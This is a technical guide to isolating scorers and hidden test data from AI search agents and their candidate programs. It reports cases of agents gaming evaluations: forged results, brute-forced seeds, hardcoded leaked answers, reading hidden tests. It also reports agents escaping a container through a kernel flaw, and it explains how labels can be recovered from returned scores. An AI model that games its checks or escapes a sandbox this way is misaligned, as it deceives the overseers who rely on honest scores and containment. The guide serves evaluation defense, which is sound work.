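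Some tasks can be scored without a clock. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested AgentDiscover on a task from Anthropic in which the score is the number of cycles a program needs on a simulated processor. For such a task, the scorer can itself run the submitted instructions on the simulator and count the cycles. Programs that must run on real hardware can't be scored this way. SplitBench doesn't support speed targets, so Houlamy and colleagues left out four tasks.

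### How well the separation holds up

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, two benchmarks for coding agents, to SplitBench. AI agents did the conversions and wrote attacks on each task's scoring. The original evaluators accepted 230 of the 429 attacks. SplitBench accepted none, but rejecting every attack was a condition for including a task, so the figure for the original evaluators is more informative.

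A second experiment tested SplitBench better by having a model, Claude Opus 5.5, try to pass each converted task without solving it. The model tried once with a general description of the design and once with the scoring code as well, but it never had the hidden answers. Of its 307 completed attempts, 64 passed, mostly because the original tests were too weak, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. The model's instructions prohibited attacks on the container or the machine, so the result supports the design of the result channel but is little evidence of the sandbox's strength.

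Three of the successful attempts show what this kind of separation can't prevent. One task requires the agent to make a library reject text that contains line breaks. The candidate left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that checked for a line break and reported a rejection. The trusted process received the right answer and couldn't detect how the candidate had produced it. This works because the answer is easy to produce without fixing the library. The classifier is much harder to fake because nobody can produce 1,000 correct labels that way.

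Full separation also takes effort. DeepSWE tasks can have thousands of regression tests, which check that existing features still work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks they converted, Houlamy and colleagues kept the original pass-or-fail reports for these tests, even though a candidate can forge those reports. They separated the tests of the new features, so a candidate can't pass by forging reports alone.

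### AgentDiscover's three places

Farahbakhsh and colleagues divide AgentDiscover between two kinds of container and a trusted host machine:

| Place | What runs there | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's container | The search agent | Its own workspace, the public files of the problem, and the network connection to its model |
| Candidate's container | A copy of the submitted program | The public inputs of the task |
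| Host machine | The server, the database of past candidates, and the program that starts the containers | The evaluator, the scores and the database password |

The agent edits `solution.py` and can test it in its own container. To submit it, the agent calls a tool on the server, naming the idea behind the program and the earlier candidates it builds on. The agent can't supply a score. The server reads `solution.py` from the workspace, runs a copy in a new container under limits that depend on the problem, stores the score in the database and returns it.

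This layout also protects the record of past scores, which CORAL keeps in a directory its agents can reach. In AgentDiscover, the agent can send any query to the database, but the database runs it in read-only mode and rejects writes. New entries must go through a few fixed tools that check their arguments. The server itself determines which session each call came from, so an agent can't submit under another's name.

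The candidate-controlled scores arose even though the agent had no access to the evaluator. In the affected tasks, the candidate's code and the scoring code ran in the same process after the program left the agent's workspace. Farahbakhsh and colleagues now require scoring to run in a separate process. Placing that process outside the candidate's container also gives it a separate file tree, which makes mistakes with file permissions less serious. The candidate's container still needs its own limits on data, as their EPLB leak showed.

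How much a container restricts a candidate depends on the container software. Farahbakhsh and colleagues support several container tools but ran all their experiments with Apptainer or its predecessor, Singularity, which are common on shared research computers. According to Apptainer's documentation, a container starts as a normal process under the user's own account, with the usual file permissions. By default, Apptainer also mounts the user's home directory and leaves the host's processes visible, so a candidate is in nearly the same position as a child process under the same account. The `--containall` option gives the candidate an empty home directory and a separate process list, and the operator then has to mount only what the candidate needs.

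### Harbor's separate verifier

AgentDiscover's server collects a single file. Some tasks produce many files or change a whole environment, and then the operator has to decide what to carry over to the scoring side. Harbor (2026), a framework that runs agents on tasks in containers, added a general way to do this in May 2026. It calls the scoring code the verifier. A task's settings can now request a separate sandbox for the verifier and list the files to copy into it. For the classifier, the settings would be:

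```
artifacts = ["/work/candidate.py"]

[verifier]
environment_mode = "separate"
```

When the agent finishes, Harbor copies the listed files and anything in a standard output directory to the same paths in the verifier's sandbox. Programs that the agent installed and processes it left running are not carried over. The scoring code can be part of the verifier's own image, so the agent never has access to it. Separate sandboxes are optional. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, the verifier runs in the agent's container by default and has access to everything the agent left there.

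If Harbor can't copy a file, it records the failure in a list and continues, according to Harbor's *Artifact Collection*. The verifier therefore has to treat a missing file as a failed submission. Prime Intellect, whose software also runs Harbor tasks, limits the copied files to 32 MiB by default. A model with ten million parameters at four bytes each exceeds that limit, so operators have to raise it for trained models.

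The verifier receives only files, so it can't examine a running process or anything that exists only in memory. This rules out tasks whose result is a web server left running, a live terminal session or a program in a particular state. Houlamy and colleagues met similar limits with SplitBench. Besides the four tasks with speed targets, they excluded three that required a running process, five that needed special privileges or system directories, and two whose results could be anywhere in the file system. All of these came from Terminal-Bench. None of the DeepSWE tasks had this problem, because their result is source code.

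Most search pipelines look for a program, so they lose little by starting each candidate themselves. If the result is a service, the agent can often submit the program and its settings for the pipeline to start. That tests whether the service works from a clean start, which is usually what the operator wants to know.

Harbor can also save some live state to files before the agent's containers shut down. For example, if an agent fills a database that runs in a separate container, Harbor copies the agent's files, stops the agent's container, and only then runs a command that writes the database's contents to a file. Leftover processes from the agent can't interfere with the database export. Commands that run in the agent's own container don't have this protection, and Harbor advises authors to trust their output no more than anything else the agent produced.

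This order doesn't fit a search loop well, since the agent has to keep working after each score. Harbor has the same difficulty in tasks with several steps, where it stops the agent's container only at the last step. During earlier steps, the agent's processes can still reach the database while Harbor copies it. A pipeline that scores a database many times in one run would have to pause the agent's container during each copy or give every submission a new database.

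Harbor separates the agent from the verifier, but the verifier often has to run the agent's code in its own sandbox. Harbor's *Overview* specifies that the test script writes the reward to a file in the same environment. If the script imports `candidate.py`, the candidate can also write a reward, as it could in the original `evaluate.py`. DeepSWE uses separate sandboxes, but it applies the agent's patch before the tests run, so any extra files in the patch are also present during testing.

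Zeng and colleagues, cited by Houlamy and colleagues, moved the verifier to a separate container with a clean image and repeatedly strengthened it against attacks. Their strongest attacker, which could read the verifier, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks.

In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed a partial remedy called the Rewardkit Worker, which runs submitted code under an unprivileged account inside the verifier's container. The expected answers remain in that container, so file permissions and the kernel must protect them. Each task's author must also decide when to use the Worker. For the classifier, the runner and scorer described earlier can do the same job inside Harbor if the test script starts the runner as a restricted process and only the test script's account can read the labels and write the reward.

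### Containers and virtual machines

Even a carefully configured container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the labels and the archive. In July 2026, according to Houlamy and colleagues, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and gain root access to the host. A candidate in a privileged container, or in one with access to Docker's control socket, can take over the host without such a flaw.

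To escape a virtual machine, the candidate would also need a flaw in the software that runs the machine. Such flaws exist, and Houlamy and colleagues note that AI agents have already found new ones. Lightweight virtual machines, such as Firecracker's, use less memory and start faster, which matters to a pipeline that starts a new sandbox for each candidate.

Running a candidate in a virtual machine doesn't stop it from printing its own score, and the pipeline will accept that score if it reads the printed text. Houlamy and colleagues say that stronger isolation wouldn't stop most of the attacks they collected, because those attacks use only access that the evaluation grants. They built SplitBench on Docker so that existing tasks would run unchanged, and the same design would work with virtual machines.

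An operator should therefore fix the result channel first, then choose the sandbox according to what the candidate might do. A container with few privileges and an up-to-date kernel is reasonable for short numerical programs from a model that only returns text. A virtual machine makes more sense when a capable agent has worked on a program for hours and can include any code in it. If the private test data is hard to replace, the scorer can run on a different machine, so that even a full escape from the candidate's sandbox doesn't expose the labels.

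## Keeping private test data out of the sandbox

With a separate scorer, the candidate can't read the classifier's test labels, but the search agent still can, because its container mounts `/evaluator`, which contains `test_labels.csv`. To fix this, the operator has to work out which process needs each private file, and when.

| Private data | Process that needs it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Scorer | After the candidate has finished |
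| Test inputs | Candidate | During scoring |
| Problem instances, such as lists of items to pack | Candidate, and the scorer to check the solution | During scoring |
| Future data, such as tomorrow's workload | Scorer, and sometimes the candidate afterwards | Once the candidate has committed to a plan |
| Random seeds | The trusted process that generates the instances | Before or during scoring |
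| Reference solutions | Scorer | After the candidate has finished |

The search agent can work without any of these, using a description of what the data look like and how they arise, along with some sample data.

### Labels and inputs

Labels are easy to place because only the scorer uses them. Test inputs are harder. A candidate can't classify an example it hasn't received, so `test_inputs.csv` has to enter the candidate's container. The files now sit in three places:

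```
agent's container
  /work/       candidate.py, train.csv
candidate's container
  /in/         runner.py, candidate.py, train.csv, test_inputs.csv
  /out/        guesses.json
outside both
  /trusted/    test_labels.csv, scorer.py
```

The agent can hold back part of `train.csv` for practice.

Both the test inputs and the labels should be hidden from the agent. The agent is a language model, so if the examples are short texts, it could label all 1,000 itself and write the answers into `candidate.py`. The score would then measure how well the agent labels text, and the classifier might have learned nothing from the training data.

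File permissions can't protect the inputs, because the candidate must read them and the agent wrote the candidate, so the pipeline must control what leaves the container. The candidate must have no network access, no directory shared with the agent, and no storage that a later candidate can read. The pipeline must also withhold the candidate's raw output from the agent, including printed text, error messages and `guesses.json`. Any copy the candidate makes of the inputs then disappears with the container. The agent still receives a score for each submission, and over many submissions it can use the scores alone to fit its programs to the hidden data.

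The pipeline in *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) archives each candidate's printed text and full error traces but doesn't show them to the agent, because a candidate could use either to leak statistics about the evaluation data. The system's access controls are weaker, since they rely on rules in its own protocol without an operating-system sandbox. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

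### Instances, future data, seeds and reference solutions

Many search problems have no labels, and the private data is the problem instances. In one of Peng and colleagues' tasks, online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and the candidate program must choose a bin for each. The evaluator uses 100 hidden sequences of 120 items. The agent is told that item sizes are whole numbers drawn uniformly at random from 20 to 100 and that each bin holds 150, so it can generate as many practice sequences as it wants. A program that packs those well should also pack the hidden ones well.

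If the runner loads a whole sequence into the candidate's process, the candidate can read later items from memory before it is supposed to see them. A trusted process can prevent this by keeping the sequence and sending the candidate one item at a time. That takes 12,000 exchanges per evaluation, or 1.2 seconds if each exchange takes 0.1 milliseconds.

A random seed is the number from which a generator computes all its values, so anyone who has the seed and the generator's code can rebuild every test instance. Hiding the seed isn't enough if it is easy to guess. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. One agent's program tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the data from the first round. It then computed the hidden rewards and chose the best option every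 time, scoring 1.0, while a genuine strategy scored about 0.4.

A program that tests 100,000 seeds a second could try all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds in about 12 hours. A 128-bit seed from the operating system's cryptographic generator makes that search infeasible. But with some non-cryptographic generators, including Python's default, a program given enough raw output can compute the remaining values without the seed. Values that must stay hidden should therefore come from a separate seed.

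A scorer often needs only a few numbers from a reference solution. Shao and colleagues describe a task from AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, in which an agent had to write a fast hash join, which combines two tables on a shared key. The agent's environment contained the expected number of matches and a checksum. A program could have returned those two values without joining anything, although the agent in that run wrote a real join. Shao and colleagues recommend computing such values only in the judge's environment, after the program has run.

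### Absent rather than forbidden

An operator can also leave private data in the sandbox and forbid access to it with an instruction in the prompt, a filter on the program's text or an access policy. The rule has to cover every way of reaching the file, and it does little against accidental leaks. Such a rule is unnecessary if the file is never mounted in the sandbox.

An operator can also check that the test data is absent more easily than that an agent obeyed a rule against reading it. Before a run, the operator can start the container and list every file in it. Checking that the agent obeyed the rule requires going through the logs afterwards, and the logs may not record every file that a program opened.

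*Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search system in which agents choose and build their own training data. The sandbox of the agent that runs the training contains neither the test data nor the correct answers, but it has a read-only copy of the evaluation script so the agent can format its output correctly. Keeping test files out of the sandbox doesn't stop an agent from collecting a test example from another source. The system also checks afterwards that no test data went into training, but the paper calls its checks guardrails rather than a complete proof of isolation.

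Prohibiting access to test answers works better when the model has no tools. In *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (2026), a model writes programs for 275 requests. Its copy of the dataset has no answer fields, and an access policy blocks the directories that hold the answers. In one version, the pipeline also prepares all the background material in advance and then turns off the model's tools, so the model can't open files. Audits of the runs found no access to the answers. A search agent that relies on a shell can't work without tools.

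### The EPLB leak

The load-balancing task EPLB shows how a forbidden file and permitted inputs can both leak test data. Large language models often divide their work among many sub-networks, called experts, and some are busier than others. A candidate sees one recorded workload and proposes how to place the experts on processors. The evaluator then scores the placement on the next recorded workload, which the candidate has to predict.

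One leak came from the workload file, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues had hidden from the agent but not from the submitted candidate programs. Reading the file raised candidates' balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. A filter that rejected programs containing certain keywords didn't stop them, because a program can assemble a file path while it runs, so the path never appears in its source code.

The other leak didn't need the file. The second workload is the hidden target for the first placement and the legitimate input for the second placement. Over a full evaluation, a candidate therefore receives almost every workload, each one step too late to be useful. But the evaluator replayed the same workloads in the same order every time, and the server sent each candidate's printed output to the agent as feedback. Candidates printed their inputs, and later candidates contained the answers as fixed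 values. Those values would have been useless if each evaluation had used new workloads. In the strongest run, hardcoding the answers raised the score from 0.153, the best honest result, to 0.201.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe 0.25 and 0.44 as "balance scores" but call the other two figures "scores", so the two gains may not be on the same scale.

The candidate's process now receives only the task's public inputs, and the directory that used to hold the private data is empty. The server also withholds printed text and exception messages from the agent. Both changes are necessary. If the server still returned this output, candidates could print their inputs for later ones to use, even with the directory empty. Withholding the output alone would still let each candidate read the private data directly.

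Withholding output makes debugging harder because the agent cannot see why a candidate failed on the hidden workloads. The agent can still run the candidate on public data in its own container and read everything it prints.

Closing both routes doesn't remove leaked workloads from candidates already in the archive. Those candidates keep their advantage until the operator switches to new recordings. Using new recordings for every evaluation would make memorised answers useless, but it would also make scores from different evaluations harder to compare.

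### How private data slip in

An operator can leave the labels out of every mount and still find them in the sandbox.

Private test data can enter the sandbox through the container image, the prepared set of files from which a container starts. Build scripts often copy a whole project directory into the image, including the test data. Shao and colleagues found that the build for another AutoLab task, which asks for the smallest neural network that can predict positions in the game Connect-3, wrote both the test inputs and their labels into the image where the agent worked. A submission could have returned the stored labels and claimed a network with no parameters, which would have earned the maximum score. The records don't show that the agent did this.

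Labels copied into an image remain there even if a later build step deletes them, because images consist of layers and a deletion in one layer only hides the file in the layer below. Programs in the container normally can't see the hidden file, but anyone with a copy of the image can extract it. It is safer to build the agent's image from a directory that has never held private data.

Leftover working files can also expose private test data. In one task from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, an agent had to fix a fault in the automation tool Ansible. Shao and colleagues found that the container still held a copy of the repository with the finished fix and the hidden tests. The agent ran those tests and confirmed that its own files matched the finished ones byte for byte. A repository's history can also contain the fix, so *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents assess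 software vulnerabilities, supplies only a snapshot of the repository, without its history.

Caches are easy to overlook because libraries fill them automatically. A library that downloads a dataset often saves all of it, including the labelled test examples, in the user's home directory. If the agent's container mounts that directory, the labels appear there the first time the evaluator runs. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' system fetches hidden data before any candidate exists and stores it in a cache that no agent can see, so the candidate's container doesn't need a network connection to download anything.

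Files computed from private data can also leak it. For example, a word list built from the training and test texts together reveals which words occur in the test set.

An audit of *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents use memory across sessions, found that shared parent directories let agents read files outside their task directory, including the reference solutions and hidden checking programs. The containers no longer include those files, but the files are still in the same repository on the host, and the paper warns that a mount added later for debugging could expose them again. The paper records the exact mounts used in the reported run. Storing private data in a separate directory outside the project would make accidental exposure less likely.

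Environment variables may hold private test data, such as a seed, or a key that unlocks it. A child process inherits all of its parent's variables unless the parent specifies otherwise. If the pipeline keeps the key to its online storage in a variable, a candidate with a network connection could use it to download the labels. The runner should start the candidate with a short, explicit list of variables. Command-line arguments need the same care, because other processes on the machine can often read them.

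A mount list can't protect test data that are public. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) notes that agents with a search tool can find a benchmark's answers in public copies while the evaluation is running. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, distinguishes this from internal leakage, in which the model has already memorized the answer and retrieves nothing. For the classifier, the most reliable solution is to collect and label 1,000 new examples and never publish them. Replacing generated problems takes much less work because the operator only has to draw a new seed.

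Scanning for leaks before a run catches some of these mistakes, but it produces many false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build other agents for scientific applications, searches everything an agent can see (the mounted files, the records of model calls and the event log) for suspicious strings, and a person then reads each match in context. The search found 348 matches across seven tasks, none of which was a real leak. For example, it flagged "ground truth", a phrase that agents also used for test cases they had made up themselves.

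An operator can reduce false alarms by placing a long random string in every private file and searching for that string. A match is then almost certainly a real copy. The method misses copies that someone has converted to another format or stripped of the string.

### Evo-Bench's mount list

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what each part of its system may read and write. The candidate is an agent harness, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools and controls how it works through a task. A search agent, called the evolver, rewrites the harness over up to 20 rounds. In each round, a second, fixed model uses the new harness to attempt 160 validation tasks.

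| Part of the system | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Evolver | Validation tasks, expected answers, scores and records of earlier attempts | The harness and a scratch directory |
| Model attempting a task | A fixed snapshot of the harness, and the task without its answer or scoring fields | Its own new workspace |
| Framework on the host | The scoring code and the definitions of the task sets | The scores and the count of rounds used |

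A task's sandbox doesn't mount the evolver's notes, the validation records, the workspaces of other tasks or the final test data. Leaving out the other workspaces prevents one attempt from reading answers or hints that another wrote down. The fixed snapshot prevents the evolver from changing the harness during evaluation.

Evo-Bench gives its search agent, the evolver, more information than the classifier's operator would. The evolver can read the expected answers to the validation tasks, because Huang and colleagues want it to find out why attempts failed. It also writes the harness that goes into every task's sandbox, so it could put the answers in the harness, and no mount can prevent this.

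Huang and colleagues scan the harness code and the records of each run for signs of copied answers. They also reserve 448 other tasks for the final score. The framework runs these only after the evolver has finished and the harness is fixed, and it sends no results back. A harness with copied answers could still do well in validation and mislead the search, but those answers wouldn't help on the final tasks. The classifier's operator could do the same by giving the agent one labelled set to study and keeping another hidden from it.

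### How often agents reach withheld data

Shao and colleagues conducted the widest survey of such leaks, auditing 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. For each suspicious event, a language model judged whether the benchmark had exposed something useful, whether the agent had used it, and whether that had raised its score. The model had to cite specific entries in the records, and a program checked that they existed.

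The audit's "hidden state" category covers withheld files that the agent could read and settings that reveal something the agent should have worked out, such as the true number of groups in a dataset. Hidden state accounted for 36 of the 352 misleading scores in the benchmarks with complete coverage, or about 10%, while published answers accounted for 303. In AutoLab, which Shao and colleagues examined separately, 8 of the 36 tasks exposed hidden state.

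Shao and colleagues don't report readable files separately, but their other figures suggest that these files accounted for a minority of the 36 misleading scores. Most of the 36 came from Frontier Science, a set of scientific research problems, where the audit found about 32 exposed settings and no readable files in 494 passing runs.

The 8 AutoLab tasks are those that exposed private test data, whether or not an agent used it. The Connect-3 labels were readable, but there is no evidence that the agent read them. In a third benchmark, MLS-Bench, some agents opened a withheld file but didn't use it in their submissions. The Ansible task is the clearest case of an agent reading withheld files and benefiting from them.

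These figures can't be read as a general rate, because for five of the benchmarks Shao and colleagues audited only runs that already looked suspicious. The judge may also have missed cases. In 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, it found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a published source. Its accuracy on withheld files is less certain, though it agreed with all 21 human labels in a sample that included files agents had opened but not used.

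The rate would probably be higher in a search pipeline, because most of the audited agents attempted a task without hundreds of rounds of selection.

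## What returned scores and error messages reveal

The pipeline computes every score from the hidden labels and returns it to the search agent, so each score reveals some information about the labels even if the agent never receives a test file. An error message can also reveal information about the test inputs. Mounts and permissions don't stop either leak, because the pipeline itself delivers the information.

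### Recovering labels from scores

Suppose the classifier's labels are all `yes` or `no`. The agent submits a program that answers `no` to all 1,000 test inputs, then a second program that changes only the first answer to `yes`. The accuracy rises by 0.001 if the first label is `yes` and falls by 0.001 if it is `no`. Finding every label this way takes 1,001 submissions. In general, n + 1 exact accuracy scores are enough to determine n binary labels.

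The agent can do this without seeing any test inputs. Shuffling the inputs before each run doesn't prevent it, because the candidate can sort them before it answers.

A submitter who chooses answers more cleverly can recover the labels with fewer submissions. However, a score on 1,000 binary labels has only 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most just under ten bits of information. If the labels are random, they hold 1,000 bits, so no method can be sure of recovering them all from fewer than 101 scores.

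Rounding the score to two decimals does little against a deliberate attack. It usually hides the effect of changing a single answer, but the agent can look for a list of answers whose accuracy is just below a rounding boundary, so that one more correct answer changes the reported score. It can usually find such a list in about ten submissions by repeated halving between the all-`no` and all-`yes` lists.

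A limit on submissions is more effective. With 100 exact scores, the one-at-a-time method reveals 99 labels, enough to raise a classifier's test accuracy from 0.80 to about 0.82. The limit has to cover the whole pipeline, since agents that share an archive can pool what they learn. But a limit also restricts the search, which needs scores to make progress.

Machine-learning competitions had this problem long before search pipelines did. Kaggle, which hosts them, ranks entrants on one part of the test set during a competition and on another part for the final ranking. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack on the first ranking in which the attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps those that are at least half right, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists at each position. The kept lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote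 adds up these small advantages.

By a normal approximation, the vote would be correct on about 57% of the classifier's 1,000 labels after 100 random lists and 71% after 1,000, but it would still be right only half the time on new examples. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 labels used for the public ranking and 8,000 others. The public score was strongly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half. They also proved that the attack works whenever scores are accurate to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. For 1,000 labels that is about 0.03, so rounding scores to 0.01 wouldn't prevent it.

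A search pipeline can do something similar without anyone intending it, because it also keeps high-scoring candidates and builds new ones from them.

### The best of 1,000 scores

Selection inflates the winning score even if every candidate is honest and no candidate depends on earlier scores. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all possible new examples, is 0.80. Its score on 1,000 random test examples varies around that value with a standard error of

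$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

or about 1.3 percentage points. Now suppose the search produces 1,000 such classifiers, all equally good and with independent errors. Some get an easier set of examples than others, relative to what they have learned, and the pipeline picks the luckiest. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 0.841, which is 4.1 points too high, although the search has found nothing better than its first candidate.

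For $N$ candidates with normally distributed errors, the average inflation is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

To derive this, let $X_1, \dots, X_N$ be the errors and take any $t > 0$. Then

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_i]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \max X_i}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{tX_i}\right] = N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and choosing $t = \sqrt{2 \ln N}/\sigma$ gives the bound. It grows slowly with the number of candidates:

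| Candidates | Average inflation, if independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 4.7 points |
| 10,000 | 4.9 points | 5.4 points |

Adding test data reduces the inflation faster than cutting the number of candidates. Quadrupling the number of test labels halves every figure in the table, whereas cutting the search from 1,000 candidates to 100 removes only about a quarter of the inflation.

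Real candidates are rarely independent. A child program usually shares most of its parent's code and makes many of the same mistakes, so a lucky test set raises both scores. If the scores of every pair of the 1,000 candidates had a correlation of 0.75, the average inflation would fall by half, to about 2 points. Blum and Hardt saw strong correlation in a Kaggle competition on photo quality. When they split the private test data at random, the scores of the 50 leading entries mostly rose or fell together, which they attribute to related classifiers failing on roughly the same examples.

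Candidates also differ in quality, so a high score reflects both merit and luck. Suppose the true accuracies of the 1,000 classifiers are normally distributed, with the same 1.26-point standard deviation as the measurement error. The winner then scores about 5.8 points above the average candidate. Half of that gap is a real difference in accuracy, so the search has picked a better-than-average classifier, but the winning score still overstates its accuracy by about 2.9 points.

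The operator can get an unbiased score by testing the winner on 1,000 new examples. The pipeline chose the winner without using those examples, so the winner's luck on the old ones doesn't affect the new score. For the equally good classifiers, the expected score returns to 0.80. Any single result still has a standard error of 0.0126, so it will usually fall between 0.775 and 0.825.

The new set works this way only once. If the operator scores ten finalists on it and reports the highest result, the reported score can again be inflated by up to 1.9 points. If the search continues using the new scores, the new set becomes another selection set.

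### The Ladder mechanism

The bound in the last calculation assumes that the candidates don't depend on earlier scores. In a search pipeline they do, and the inflation can be much larger. The agent that recovers every label from 1,001 scores ends with a candidate whose test accuracy is 1.000, while the bound allows only 4.7 points of inflation for 1,000 candidates. To cover this case, $N$ has to count every candidate the agent could have written under any sequence of scores. The pipeline can reduce that number by returning less information.

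Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism returns a new score only if a candidate's accuracy exceeds the best score returned so far by more than a step size that the operator chooses. The pipeline then rounds the accuracy to a multiple of the step, stores it and returns it. Otherwise, it returns the stored score again. With a step of 0.01 and a stored score of 0.83, a candidate with an accuracy of 0.846 receives 0.85. Candidates with accuracies of 0.838 and 0.600 both receive 0.83, so the agent can't tell them apart.

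With a step of 0.01, the stored score can rise only about 100 times, however many candidates the agent submits. The timing and size of those rises determine the full history of replies. There are therefore far fewer possible histories than with exact scores, so the agent could reach fewer candidates.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step size, the stored score stays close to the true accuracy of the best candidate submitted so far. For $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the error is with high probability at most of order

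$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With ordinary scores, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt also show that no mechanism can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, so the Ladder may not be the best possible.

The guarantee holds regardless of how the agent chooses its candidates, provided that the test examples are independent random draws from the distribution the operator cares about and the score is an average of bounded per-example values. It covers only the best score, because the mechanism gives no estimate for candidates that don't improve on it.

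The guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 1,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and the best step size, the theorem bounds the error at about 0.36 with 95% confidence, which is too loose to be useful for a classifier with an accuracy near 0.80. A million labels would lower the bound to about 0.035. The case for using the Ladder on smaller sets therefore depends on how it performs in experiments.

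For those experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step. It compares the new candidate with the previous best on each test example, takes the standard deviation $s$ of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than $s/\sqrt{n}$. If the two classifiers disagree on 50 of the 1,000 examples, the new one needs at least 8 more correct answers. If they disagree on 320, the average for two unrelated classifiers with an accuracy of 0.80, it needs about 18 more. A candidate similar to the previous best can therefore receive a new score for a smaller gain. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic, because it ignores both the repeated testing and the agent's use of earlier scores.

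Under the majority-vote attack, this version's score showed only a small bias, about the amount expected from picking the best of the random lists. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from the photo-quality competition through it. The ranking nearly matched Kaggle's, with a few places swapped among the top ten. That competition had little overfitting to correct, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder did no harm there.

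The Ladder hampers a search pipeline more than a competition. A competitor mainly wants to know whether an entry is the best so far, but a pipeline also uses scores to choose parents and keep a varied archive. It can't do either if a near miss and a complete failure both receive 0.83. One solution is to use two hidden sets, returning ordinary scores from the first to guide the search and applying the Ladder to the second to check whether the best candidates are really improving.

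*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) considers a competitor who holds several accounts, each with its own Ladder and stored score. In its analysis, the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten islands that share an archive resemble these accounts, so the pipeline should use one Ladder with a single stored score for all of them.

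### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe another approach, Thresholdout, which returns detailed results only when a candidate's average scores on two datasets differ too much. The analyst can examine the first dataset freely but can reach the second, the holdout, only through Thresholdout. For each candidate, Thresholdout compares the two averages, with some random noise in the comparison. If they are close, it only confirms this, and the analyst keeps using the average from the first dataset. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average with noise added.

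As long as the candidates do equally well on both sets, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any one example can change the output. The analyst can barely detect a single example's effect, and so can't tailor a candidate to it.

The guarantee again requires independent random examples. With these, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst overfits at most a quadratic number of times. *The Generic Holdout (2018)* identifies this cap on overfitting as the main limit. Its method is for confirming finished hypotheses, so a search pipeline would use it to check final candidates, not to guide each turn.

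An operator who applies Thresholdout to the classifier should choose an open dataset of labelled examples that the agent can see but the candidate doesn't train on. Many classifiers score almost 1.00 on their own training examples and much lower on new ones. If the operator used `train.csv` for the comparison, nearly every candidate would trigger a noisy reply, and the allowance would soon run out.

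Dwork and colleagues' second method, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout, such as whether a candidate's accuracy is at least 0.85. It works best when one of the two answers is rare. If 10 of 1,000 candidates pass, about 78 bits are enough to record all 1,000 answers, compared with up to 10,000 bits for 1,000 exact scores.

A pipeline can also keep official scores out of the search. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), agents looked for faster GPU programs using only the system's own timings, and no agent saw an official score, a rank or a submission result. This suits tasks where the agents can measure the goal themselves. A little information still got through, because people used the public standings to decide how many search slots to give each problem. The agents received only that number, which is a very coarse signal.

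### Hidden Consistent Evaluation in AIRA2

The best evidence on how much selection misleads real search agents comes from MLE-bench, where agents enter past Kaggle competitions and win medals based on where they would have placed. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that choose their final submission by its score on validation data held out from the training set. Choosing by test score instead raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The usual explanation was that the agents had overfitted to their validation data.

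Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested that explanation with a protocol they call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Before the search begins, the pipeline splits the labelled data at random into three parts and uses the same split for every candidate and every repeat of the run:

| Part | Share | Use | Who sees the labels or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 80% | Training the candidates | Agents see everything |
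| Search set | 10% | Scoring candidates during the search | Agents see only the scores |
| Selection set | 10% | Choosing the final candidate | Neither the agents nor the search sees anything |

Agents never report their own scores. When an agent submits a candidate, the pipeline scores it in a separate container with the same software as the agent's container. The pipeline also scores the candidate on the competition's test set at the same time, but does not pass this score to the agents or the program that runs the search. After the search ends, the pipeline picks the candidate that does best on the selection set.

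The main drawback is that candidates train on only 80% of the labelled examples, and the pipeline doesn't retrain the winner on the remaining 20%. An operator who wants the strongest final classifier could retrain it on them, but would then have no hidden examples left to check the result.

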